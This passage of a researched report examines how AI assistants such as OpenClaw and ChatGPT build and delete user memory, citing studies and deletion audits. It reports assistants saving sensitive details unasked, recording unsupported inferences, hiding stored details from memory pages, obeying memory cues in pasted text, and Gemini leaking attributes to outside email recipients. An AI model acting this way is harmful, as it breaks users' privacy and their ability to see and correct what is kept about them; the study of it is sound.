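180,000 − 28,000 = 152,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window, and

980,000 − 28,000 = 952,000 tokens with a window of one million.

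The agent with the smaller context window saves notes to disk about six times as often, because OpenClaw prompts the model to write things down when it reaches the window's limit. A smaller window therefore doesn't necessarily restrict what an assistant can learn about its user.

### MemGPT, Letta and Hermes Agent

The flush closely resembles *MemGPT*, a 2023 design by Packer, Wooders and colleagues that treated the context window like a computer's main memory and outside storage like its disk. When the window was nearly full, the software sent the model a warning. The model could then save important information before the software removed older messages and added them to a running summary. The model could also edit a small block of text in the window that held facts about the user and the agent's persona.

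MemGPT's successor, Letta, has a separate editable block labelled "human" for what the agent knows about the person. Feng and colleagues found a similar feature in the coding tool Letta Code, which has a default template for notes on the user, including their motivations and frustrations. With certain settings on, compaction in Letta Code can also start a background process that revises the agent's memory.

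Hermes Agent, another open-source assistant, keeps a MEMORY.md and a USER.md. OpenClaw can import both files, along with memory from Codex and Claude Code, into a folder that its agent can search. The import leaves the originals in place, so a user who switches assistants may have two copies of the same profile to maintain.

### One remark, from chat to a later session

Suppose the grant applicant uses OpenClaw and tells it on a Monday, "I get migraines, so I can only read for about 20 minutes." The example is invented, but the steps come from OpenClaw's documentation.

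1. On Monday, the remark is in the conversation. In the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, the default is to start a new session with the first message after 4 a.m. If the context hasn't filled up by then, and the agent hasn't saved anything on its own initiative, the remark may remain only in the stored transcript.

2. If the context does fill up, the model can add a line about the migraines to Monday's note. The remark stops here if the model leaves it out, the flush fails, the user has turned flushing off, or the agent isn't allowed to write to the workspace.

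3. On Tuesday, the user types /new. Monday's note loads, and the migraines are in the context from the start. From Wednesday, the note no longer loads automatically, so the remark has an effect only if the agent searches for it.

4. A scheduled background process called dreaming looks for notes worth moving into MEMORY.md. To qualify, an item needs a high enough score, and the agent must have recalled it often enough and in response to sufficiently varied searches. Most of Monday's details probably stop here.

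5. Weeks later, a new session loads MEMORY.md with the line about migraines. The line could still be missing, because OpenClaw shortens the loaded copy if the file is too long and excludes the file if its records mark it as untrusted.

If the user says "remember that I get migraines", the agent writes it to a file straight away. The agent can also update USER.md during an ordinary conversation, as the template encourages it to.

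Dreaming is now on by default, though Feng and colleagues describe it as optional, which it used to be. Its requirement for varied searches probably favours personal facts. The migraines could come up when the agent plans a trip, arranges a long meeting or drafts a report, whereas the fund's cap on equipment spending would come up only in searches about one budget. This is a prediction from the rules, and actual results would also depend on how the agent searches.

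OpenClaw's listed conditions for dreaming don't check whether a fact is personal, even though MEMORY.md is meant for other kinds of information. Dreaming excludes material from untrusted sources but accepts items that originated with either the owner or the agent. The agent's guess that "the user gets anxious about deadlines" could therefore become a lasting record without the user ever having said it. GAIA, another assistant in the study by Feng and colleagues, is instructed to accept only the user's own statements as evidence, so that its guesses aren't recorded as facts.

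The remark may also be saved repeatedly. After Monday's note loads into Tuesday's session, the next flush could record the migraines again in different words. The software's check for repetition would miss the duplicate because it catches copied text but not paraphrases.

### Does a record of the user build up?

The code and documentation show that personal facts can accumulate, but there is much less evidence about how many do. Jin and colleagues argue that sensitive information in OpenClaw's stored state can outlast the interaction that produced it and affect the agent's behaviour later and in other channels. Instructions planted by an attacker can persist in the same way, as can errors. Jin and colleagues base their argument on the system's architecture, and Feng and colleagues also read the code without running it, so neither study can show what a typical user's files contain after a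 year.

Memory may also fail to build up. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) found continuity unreliable. OpenClaw's documentation from the following month supports this finding. It described memory as still evolving and advised users that "It helps to remind the model to store memories". OpenClaw has since given USER.md its own rules and turned dreaming on by default, so these early problems are a weak guide to how the current version behaves. A better test would be to run the current version for several months with planted personal facts and count how many reach each file and how many load into a new session.

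A saved preference may not have much effect either. The July version of OpenClaw's *User model* cites *PrefEval*, which found that models follow a user's preferences much less reliably as a conversation gets longer. It also cites *HorizonBench*, in which systems often chose a preference the user had since changed. OpenClaw writes preferences as current instructions partly in response to these results.

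Unreliable memory is more dangerous when a note limits what the agent may do. OpenClaw recommends recording in the note who set the limit, when it applies and when it expires. The extracted constraint list lacked this scope and expiry. Recording these details is optional, though, and OpenClaw warns that memory doesn't enforce policy. That warning also applies to the "hard rule" that Yue's agent wrote into MEMORY.md. For firm limits, OpenClaw recommends its approval settings or a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach.

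### Local files and the user's control

One reply to concerns about profiling is that OpenClaw's users can see everything. OpenClaw lists "No hidden state" as a design principle and says users can inspect and edit all of its memory with a text editor. This helps the grant applicant, who can open MEMORY.md, find the line about migraines and delete it. OpenAI's encrypted compaction item doesn't allow this, and if a company held the profile, the applicant would depend on the controls the company offered.

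But being able to read a profile doesn't stop it from forming, and users may not know there is anything to read, because the flush is silent and dreaming runs in the background. DREAMS.md records what dreaming has done, but the data dreaming uses to rank candidates is in a database, which is harder to read than a text file.

Storing the files locally doesn't keep their contents on the computer. OpenClaw sends the model whatever it loads from them, which usually means sending it to the company that runs the model. OpenClaw advises users who want to keep the flush local to choose a local model and make sure any backup models are local too. Memory search can also send text elsewhere, because its default provider is OpenAI, which converts notes into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). A user could therefore chat with a local model and still send their notes to OpenAI,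 unless they changed the search settings.

Erasing a fact completely can mean deleting it from several places. After the applicant deletes the line from MEMORY.md, the migraines may still be mentioned in a daily note, in DREAMS.md, in the transcript or in files imported from another assistant. OpenClaw's "memory reset" command clears only derived data, such as the search index, and keeps the memory files and past sessions. A separate command for forgetting also leaves the original conversation in place.

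The notes can also outlast the transcript of the conversation. By default, OpenClaw deletes archived transcripts after 30 days, according to the July version of its *Session management deep dive*. The memory documentation gives no such limit for daily notes or MEMORY.md. After a month, the model's notes could be the only record of what the applicant said, and no one could check them against the original.

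Other people may be able to read the files too. When several people share an installation, each can have a personal USER.md, which the software loads for their sessions. OpenClaw describes this as "prompt selection, not filesystem secrecy", because tools, plugins and shared transcripts can still expose one person's information to another. It tells users not to put secrets in these files. USER.md is also meant to include the owner's relationships, but the relatives and colleagues it describes may have no way to see or correct what it contains.

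### Answers to the five questions

1. Who wrote the record? Mostly the agent. The model in the current session writes the daily notes, and dreaming selects what goes into MEMORY.md. The user can write or change any of the files.

2. Is it about the person or the task? USER.md is about the person. MEMORY.md is meant for other lasting facts, and the daily notes mix the two.

3. How long does it last? It lasts until someone removes or replaces it. A daily note stops loading automatically after a day or two, but the agent can still search it.

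4. Does it change later answers? It is designed to, especially USER.md, which consists of instructions. OpenClaw starts normally without that file, so a user could measure the effect by moving it elsewhere, starting a new session and repeating a request.

5. Can the person read and erase it? The owner can do both with a text editor, which is more control than Claude's or OpenAI's compaction gives the user of an app. To erase a fact everywhere, they also have to find the copies in other files and in the transcripts.

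## ChatGPT's memory: a profile written in the background

ChatGPT's memory condenses many separate chats into a description of the user. It carries information from one chat to the next, whereas a compaction summary keeps a single task going. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the current system, gives the aim as "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you".

ChatGPT's memory shows what a model writes when it summarizes the user. It also reaches far more people than any coding agent. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion in late September 2026, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, though some of them will have turned memory off.

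### From a list of notes to a prose profile

OpenAI divides the feature's history into three stages. The first, saved memories, launched in April 2024 after a small test. ChatGPT wrote short entries to a list during conversations and used them in later chats. OpenAI now says the system relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore, and compares it to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

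The early system was more active than that description suggests. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said from the start that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". Data from real users, discussed below, show that ChatGPT nearly always picked up the details itself.

The second stage began in April 2025, when OpenAI added a background process called dreaming. It drew on the user's chat history, so a detail could enter memory long after the user mentioned it. Willison describes the result as a detailed summary of past conversations that ChatGPT updated frequently and inserted into the context of every new chat. This resembles a running summary but continues after each episode ends.

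Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* prints part of one such summary. The summary refers to "assumed user preferences" and labels one of them, a liking for structured formatting, as high confidence. It bases this general preference on the user's requests for structured answers in several chats, particularly on technical subjects. The wording may not be exact, because the text came from ChatGPT itself, which sometimes put memories under the wrong heading when printing its instructions.

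The third stage, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V3, began on June 4, 2026. Dreaming had previously supplemented the saved list, but it can now work without one. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Paying subscribers in the US got it first, and Kosmo reports that OpenAI later extended it to other countries and plans. (OpenClaw's background process is also called dreaming, but the two are separate systems.)

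### How dreaming keeps the profile current

Dreaming draws on many conversations and revises the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. ChatGPT can then go back to recommending restaurants near the user's home.

Adding the year also turns a temporary plan into a permanent fact. A compaction summary could drop the grant applicant's Friday deadline once it had passed, but dreaming could record that the user applied to the city arts fund in 2026. This might help with next year's application, but it also means finished tasks can become part of the user's profile. OpenAI doesn't say how the process decides which old entries to remove.

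OpenAI also doesn't say in the announcement whether dreaming starts from the original chats each time or rewrites the previous profile. If it rewrites the profile, an early mistake could carry forward, as it can in a running summary. But dreaming can at least return to the chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, if a user deletes the memories in the summary, turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. Because the chat history serves as a backup, a fact missing from today's profile could return in a later one.

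The context window limits how much of this material ChatGPT can use at once, but not how much it can draw on over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says there is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history. The profile does have a capacity, which the June update doubled for paying subscribers, but OpenAI doesn't say how large it is.

Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, so the profile could include details the user never typed into ChatGPT, such as something a relative wrote in an email.

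### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI tested three abilities: recalling facts about the user, following the user's preferences, and answering correctly when time had passed since the original chat. In the scores reported by The Decoder, fact recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one. Following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and answering correctly after time had passed rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

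OpenAI's own tests mostly reward ChatGPT for using the information it has about the user. The recall test, for example, rewards correct use of relevant facts. OpenAI doesn't describe a test of whether ChatGPT should have kept a detail, or how often the profile contains false details. It does count "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, so OpenAI's second test may measure some kinds of restraint.

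OpenAI also publishes pairs of answers to the same request. When planning a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT covers the usual tourist districts without memory, but with memory it builds the trip around wildlife photography. It also describes the user's need for air conditioning as "unusually strict" and favors restaurants with reservations because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. In another pair, the user asks for late takeout, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore when its memory is out of date and places near the user's home in California when it is current.

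The improvement in these examples is obvious, and the user didn't have to repeat anything. OpenAI chose them to promote the feature, so we can't tell from them how much a typical answer changes. The examples also show that the profile can be specific enough to include where the user lives, how they sleep and what makes them uncomfortable when eating alone.

### What the summary page leaves out

Users can read ChatGPT's profile of them on a memory summary page, unlike the encrypted item that OpenAI's compaction service returns. They can type a correction, highlight a passage to change it, or add information.

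However, the page doesn't show the whole memory. OpenAI says it can leave out less relevant details, anything "unsuitable for the summary", and material from sources it doesn't list individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Some omissions are reasonable, since few people would read a page that listed everything.

A company might also leave out details because users would object to them. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's search engine Bing, on an early plan to let users see and edit their profiles. People reacted badly to lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it". This example shows that the page users can read can be a softened version of the record behind it, though it comes from a different company's product and isn't evidence of what ChatGPT's profiles contain.

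ChatGPT can also list sources under an answer, such as the past chat, file or email that helped personalize it, but OpenAI says the list may not include every factor. These gaps matter most when ChatGPT has inferred something about the user. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption is harder to see and can affect many later answers. The reviewer still recommends that most people leave the feature on, because it saves them from repeating themselves.

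### Changes since June

OpenAI has adjusted the controls several times since the launch, according to its release notes:

- **June 12:** Users could delete the memories shown on the summary page and turn memory off in one step.
- **August 14:** Users could separate an existing project's memory from the rest of their chats, so that neither draws on the other.
- **August 27:** Temporary chats, which don't add to memory, gained an option to use what is already there.
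- **September 21:** A new Privacy Center brought the relevant information and links to settings together.
- **October 20:** Users could lock chats. New messages in a locked chat don't personalize regular chats, though ChatGPT keeps what it had already remembered.

None of these replaced the June system, and Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* lists no new memory system up to December 2.

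OpenAI introduced dots, its always-on assistants, on September 29. A dot keeps working between conversations and has the same memory whether the user reaches it in the app or by text message. When a person uses one assistant for more of their life, the profile has more information to draw on.

### The Algorithmic Self-Portrait

The best published evidence on what ChatGPT writes about people comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). They recruited 80 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The participants used their GDPR rights to get a copy of their data from OpenAI, then donated it.

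When ChatGPT saved a memory, it used an internal tool that left a record in the chat data. Dash and colleagues searched for these records and traced each one to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each. The conversations that produced these memories contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved a memory roughly once every 11 user messages.

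Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked. The researchers detected requests by searching for trigger words. They may have missed some, because the examples they give are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search found only one request in three, ChatGPT would still have written about 88% of the entries without being asked.

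ChatGPT saved memories without being asked, but users could see them. In September 2024, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice from which users could open the list of memories and delete entries. Users still had to notice an entry and object to it after it was saved, whereas with an explicit request they would have decided in advance.

### What the entries contained

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. An entry could have more than one label.

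| Type of information | Entries containing it | People with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Sensitive entries were uncommon, but many people had at least one. Health information appeared in 61% of the specially protected entries and only about 4% of all entries, yet 35% of participants had some saved. A user could therefore read a dozen harmless entries and wrongly conclude that the rest were harmless too.

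The first two rows are less certain than the third. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 100 English entries. They agreed with each other 88% of the time on personal and specially protected data, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time. The 28% may also be too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Every entry is attached to someone's account, so even "prefers short answers" could count.

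For psychological information, the model's labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The category comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's mental states. It is broad, covering emotions, beliefs, knowledge, intentions and desires, and "desires" includes ordinary preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%.

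Much of the 52% is therefore probably mundane, but some of it is intimate. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. Another recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. A third recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little access to their doctors and little money.

Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting goals over passing moods. They report that desires and intentions make up nearly 90% of the psychological entries, but that figure is the sum of two categories that can overlap, so the true share is between 73% and 89%. The pattern still fits OpenAI's stated aim of saving details that will be useful later. The constraint extractor and OpenClaw's memory flush also favour lasting information.

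### How closely the entries matched the user's words

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, in which they included earlier memories. They report this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users had said, and Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* repeats it as the share of memories traceable to the user's words.

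| What the researchers compared the entry with | Words found there | Average support rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | 47% | 3.40 |
| All the user's messages so far in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Those messages and earlier memories from the same conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| All of the above and memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The rise from 63% to 84% came from adding ChatGPT's own earlier memories. Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may influence new ones. Part of the rise could also come from stock phrases such as "the user wants", which appear in many memories but rarely in a user's messages. Either way, a false memory would count as support for a later one that repeated it.

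The last column is a better guide to accuracy. GPT-4o rated how well the history supported each entry. With the fullest history, it rated 77% of entries as stated in or paraphrased from the history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In a check of 50 entries, its ratings matched the researchers' about 94% of the time.

Most entries were therefore faithful, but about 9% had weak support or none, which is nearly three per person. Some of these may have been accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is plausible and harmless, but ChatGPT could make the same kind of guess from a question about an illness and save a diagnosis that the user doesn't have.

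### How far the findings reach

The participants were not typical users. To take part, they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Two-thirds were under 35, nearly three-quarters were men, and almost all lived in the US or Europe. People who agree to donate their chats may also have less to hide. If so, the reported shares of sensitive information would be too low.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports less alarming results from a larger set of donated data. ChatGPT had saved 12,112 memories for 766 people, or about 16 each, half as many per person as in the smaller study. All but a small fraction were mundane.

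The study by Dash and colleagues also predates the June 2026 system and covers entries that ChatGPT saved during a conversation, not the profile that dreaming writes afterwards. Because the new process can compare many chats before writing anything, it might make fewer mistakes, but it might also draw more inferences. A comparable study would need access to the full profile, which the summary page doesn't provide.

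### Sensitive information and the case for control

In 2024, OpenAI said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Its help page still had a similar policy when Dash and colleagues checked in January 2026. If their labels are right, about 144 entries held specially protected data. Only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request, so ChatGPT saved at least 60 or so of the protected ones without one.

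Steering a model away from something is weaker than forbidding it, but there might have been many more such entries without the policy. The current help page sets lower expectations, warning that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". OpenAI is stricter with ChatGPT for Healthcare, where the new memory is off by default and users should not enter patients' protected health information while using the memory feature.

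OpenAI responds to privacy concerns by saying that users are in control. They can turn memory off, correct it, or use a temporary chat. Where the option is available, they can also return to the old list of saved memories, which some people would prefer. *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the list as a notebook the user controlled, and complains that the new system forgets important things while bringing up outdated ones. This is one user's experience, and it conflicts with OpenAI's scores for freshness. Users who have both options can choose between a list they can inspect entry by entry and a profile that updates itself but is harder to check.

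Most of these controls also require the user to act after ChatGPT has remembered something. Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that would warn users before they send a revealing message and suggest a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with about 36 messages, the researchers judged that the answers remained useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. The approach works less well when a useful answer depends on the personal detail. The grant applicant could ask how people with migraines read long documents, but ChatGPT would then lack the information it needs to send this user one section at a time.

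Removing a detail later takes several steps. Suppose the applicant wants ChatGPT to forget the migraines. "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the detail itself to delete it from the memory summary and any saved memory, delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones, and remove it from files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The next section describes an audit of what such controls do in practice in five assistants.

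### Answers to the five questions

1. Who wrote the record? ChatGPT did, and since 2025 it has done much of the writing in the background. Users can correct or add to the result, but in the donated data they had requested only 4% of the entries.

2. Is it about the person or the task? It is about the person by design. Ongoing projects are included because they are part of what the user is doing.

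3. How long does it last? It lasts across chats with no stated end date, and dreaming can rewrite an expired plan as a dated event. If the user turns off the chat history setting, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats remain.

4. Does it change later answers? Yes. OpenAI's paired answers show large differences in what ChatGPT recommends. Memory can also affect web searches, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a search for restaurants.

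5. Can the person read and erase it? They can read a summary that may be incomplete. They can erase a detail by removing it from memory and from every source, but a single chat they overlook could bring it back. Turning memory off also doesn't stop OpenAI from using some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

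## Testing what assistants store, show and delete

ChatGPT users who follow OpenAI's steps for removing a detail can't easily check whether it is gone. In 2026, researchers tested deletion by giving invented facts to memory systems they had built and to five commercial assistants, deleting the facts and then asking about them.

### Codes planted in chat histories

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of a memory affects what people can extract from it. They took 500 sets of past chats from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, and planted three random codes in each. In a typical case, the user mentioned that their private session token was XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a model that reproduced a planted code almost certainly got it from memory.

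The system stored the chats as the user's original messages, as key personal facts, or as a one-sentence summary of each session. When someone asked a question, it found the most relevant records and gave them to the model. Chen and colleagues measured

useful recall = questions answered correctly ÷ questions that required knowledge of the user

extraction rate = codes reproduced exactly ÷ codes planted.

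An answer counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to the expected answer or contained all of that answer's main words. To extract the codes, the researchers asked for them directly, asked what the model remembered about the user, and tried to get around its safeguards.

| Model | Measure | Original messages | Key facts | One-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Recall | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
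| Gemma 3 12B | Extraction | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Recall | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Extraction | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (100 sets of chats) | Recall | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (100 sets of chats) | Extraction | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Storing key facts instead of original messages cut extraction on Gemma by 60% and lowered recall by only five points. Giving the model fewer records was a worse way to protect the codes. With original messages, cutting the records from six to one lowered Gemma's extraction rate from 0.90 to 0.47, but recall also fell from 0.66 to 0.46.

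### Why a profile can survive when the codes don't

Extraction tests that use random codes are weak evidence that summarizing protects privacy with little loss of usefulness. Summaries tend to lose a random code because it doesn't help the assistant with anything else, and getting one character wrong counts as a failure to extract it. A fact such as "The user gets migraines" is more likely to remain because it is useful in many conversations and keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

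Results from a stricter scoring method support this explanation. Chen and colleagues split the expected answers into separate facts and marked which ones had to be exact. Gemma's recall of exact details fell from 0.40 with the original messages to 0.37 with key facts and 0.32 with one-sentence summaries. Its recall of facts that could be paraphrased hardly changed, at about 0.44 and 0.43.

The key-fact method also has the model pick out personal facts, so its output is a user profile by design. A system could leak no codes and still describe its user accurately, so the drop in leaked codes doesn't show that a profile is gone. To test for a profile, researchers would have to plant facts such as a diagnosis and look for paraphrases as well as exact copies.

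Summaries don't reliably remove codes either. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 remarks in long conversations, such as one giving a new door code and the building manager's name. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, copied the exact secret into its summaries or lists of facts in 60 cases. A user would probably want an assistant to remember a door code, whereas the session tokens had no obvious use, which may explain part of the difference.

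### Deleting the original and its copies

Chen and colleagues then deleted the codes from 50 sets of chats and tried to extract them again. With key-fact summaries on Gemma, deleting only the original message left the code recoverable in 21% of cases, the same as with no deletion. The summaries had copied about a fifth of the codes, and deleting the originals didn't affect those copies. With GPT-4o-mini, the code was still recoverable in 22% of cases.

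Three other methods brought extraction to zero on both models:

- rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages
- removing the code from every record
- replacing the code with a "redacted" marker everywhere

The result is encouraging, but the test used random codes, and a program can find every exact copy of a code with a simple search. Real deletion requests are usually about facts that a model may have reworded, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect reworded copies. Many memory systems don't attempt this kind of deletion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, finds that the usual approach to forgetting is to make old records less likely to come up in a search, which leaves them in place.

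Asking the model to forget is even less effective. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave two small OpenAI models facts about 100 invented people, asked them to remove one fact about each person, and then asked about that fact. The models still answered correctly 96% and 98.5% of the time, because the fact remained in the conversation. Ohrimenko also gives examples from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its replies to those messages can still reveal what they contained.

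Searching for messages with a similar meaning finds more copies, but deleting the matches also removes unrelated material. On 20 of the invented people, one setting reduced correct answers about the deleted facts to 9%, but accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. A more aggressive setting removed almost all trace of the deleted facts but cut accuracy on the facts to be kept to about 26%.

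### Tracking what the model had read

A more reliable method is to record what the model had in its context whenever it wrote something. If a user deletes a message, the system can then delete every reply or summary the model wrote with that message in view, and everything it wrote from those. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, works this way. After deletion, its models answered only 2.5% of questions about the deleted facts but still answered questions about the remaining facts almost perfectly.

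Ameur and colleagues apply the same rule using encryption. Their system, Linera, computes the key for each summary partly from the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the key for one message makes every summary derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups, without the system having to find them. In the test with 71 secrets, someone with all the files and the current keys could recover 70 after ordinary deletion. If every record had its own unrelated key, they could still recover 67, because the model's summaries remained readable. With Linera, they could recover none.

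The drawback is that the rule also erases summaries that never mentioned the deleted detail. If a user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a summary based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)ᶠ.

When 1% of messages are deleted, a summary based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on a hundred has a 37% chance. In the experiment, notes written from whole sessions and earlier summaries depended on about 180 messages each, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of them. The same deletion erased only 3.8% of notes written from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost notes from the remaining messages restored the system's ability to answer questions but required more computation.

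A running summary is the worst case for this rule, because the latest version depends on every message since the start. Deleting a remark from the first hour would invalidate every summary written since, and the system could rebuild them only if the developer had kept the original messages. Keeping those messages makes it easier to erase one detail later, but it requires storing everything the user said.

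Tracking is also limited because neither system removes what the user said elsewhere. If the grant applicant in the earlier example mentioned migraines in three messages and deleted one, the next summary could still include the migraines because of the other two. DeLLM can search for related messages, but this search is as imprecise as the one above and could easily miss that "I usually run next to the Seine" also suggests that someone lives in Paris.

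### An audit of five commercial assistants

The donated data in the previous section showed what ChatGPT had written about real people, but not what remained after they deleted it. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, covering areas such as health, family, money and major life events. Where possible, they chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess.

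The researchers ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026. In some runs, the invented person revealed the attributes during ordinary tasks, such as getting help with an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In others, the person pasted in text that happened to contain words like "remember". The researchers then checked each assistant's memory before deleting anything, after deleting the chats, and after deleting both the chats and the saved memories.

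GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer revealed the right attribute. Its judgments matched human labels on 99% of a 500-answer sample, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

### What the assistants stored and showed

To separate lasting memory from chat history, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats, looked at the memory page, and asked questions. An attribute counted as stored if it appeared on the page or in any of the answers. The table gives percentages of the 83 attributes after ordinary conversations. (Replika's total comes from the published average for the five assistants.)

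| Assistant | Stored | Revealed when asked about the attribute | Shown on the memory page | Mentioned when asked "What do you remember about me?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81 | 71 | 40 | 31 |
| Replika | 59 | 48 | 39 | 42 |
| Copilot | 40 | 35 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 34 | 30 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude | 31 | 25 | 25 | 6 |

ChatGPT stored every attribute about finances, personal history and life events, and 91% of those about health. Claude stored the least overall but kept all the financial attributes. No memory page showed passport, phone or social security numbers. The assistants may have safeguards for such numbers, but a page that omits them can still describe someone's illness, divorce or debts.

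Specific questions revealed on average 21 percentage points more than the memory pages did, or about 18 more attributes per person. Jarin and colleagues report this gap as "around 20%". It ranged from zero for Claude to 35 points for Copilot. Copilot and Gemini showed no memories at all, so the average is not a good estimate for any one product. The gap is larger when the pages are compared with everything the audit found, because they showed less than half of the stored attributes.

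The gap may be due to hidden memory, or to the assistants still drawing on chats that the researchers had deleted but the companies had not yet fully removed. Either way, a user who relied on the memory page would underestimate what the assistant could say about them. Asking the assistant to summarize its memories wasn't a good substitute, especially with Claude.

Four of the five assistants stored more when pasted text contained memory cues. The share stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude, but fell for Replika. The assistants apparently couldn't always distinguish a user's instruction from the same words in a document.

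The audit's adversarial tests sometimes drew out details that an assistant had not given when asked directly, so a denial doesn't prove that the assistant has no record. In a separate test, Gemini included stored details in emails to outside recipients, revealing 59 of the 83 attributes at least once.

### What remained after deletion

For the deletion test, Jarin and colleagues used the controls available to any user and then waited 48 hours. The next table gives the percentage of specific questions that each assistant answered with the correct attribute. The figures are lower than the storage figures because they count every attempt, whereas an attribute counted as stored if it appeared once. (Two of Replika's figures again come from averages.)

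| Assistant | Ordinary conversations: only chats deleted | Ordinary conversations: everything deleted | Pasted text: only chats deleted | Pasted text: everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35 | 27 | 46 | 28 |
| Replika | 26 | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| Copilot | 25 | 24 | 33 | 2 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0 | 21 | 8 |
| Claude | 10 | 1 | 19 | 5 |

Deletion worked well for Claude and for Gemini after ordinary conversations, but much less well for ChatGPT. Guessing may explain some correct answers about attributes with few possible values, such as gender. It can't easily explain how ChatGPT could still report that one person had ulcerative colitis, was estranged from their parents and had received a particular US work visa. Asking the same questions from an account where the facts had never been shared would show how much guessing contributes.

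The results don't show that the companies keep these details permanently. The researchers waited 48 hours to allow for the time companies say deletion can take. But OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete some of what ChatGPT has learned from past chats, so the test may have come too early. Repeating the questions after two or three months would show whether deletion was slow or had failed.

The ranking of the products is also uncertain. Copilot answered 24% of questions after deletion in one set of runs and 2% in the other, and the difference in how it received the facts doesn't obviously explain the gap. The test used just two invented people, so a problem with one account could have a large effect. The companies also keep changing their products. The free accounts probably still used ChatGPT's older memory system, since paying subscribers got the new one first.

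### What the GDPR requires of copies

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organization whether it is processing personal data about them and get a copy. They can also ask where the data came from and how long the organization will keep it. Article 17 gives them the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances.

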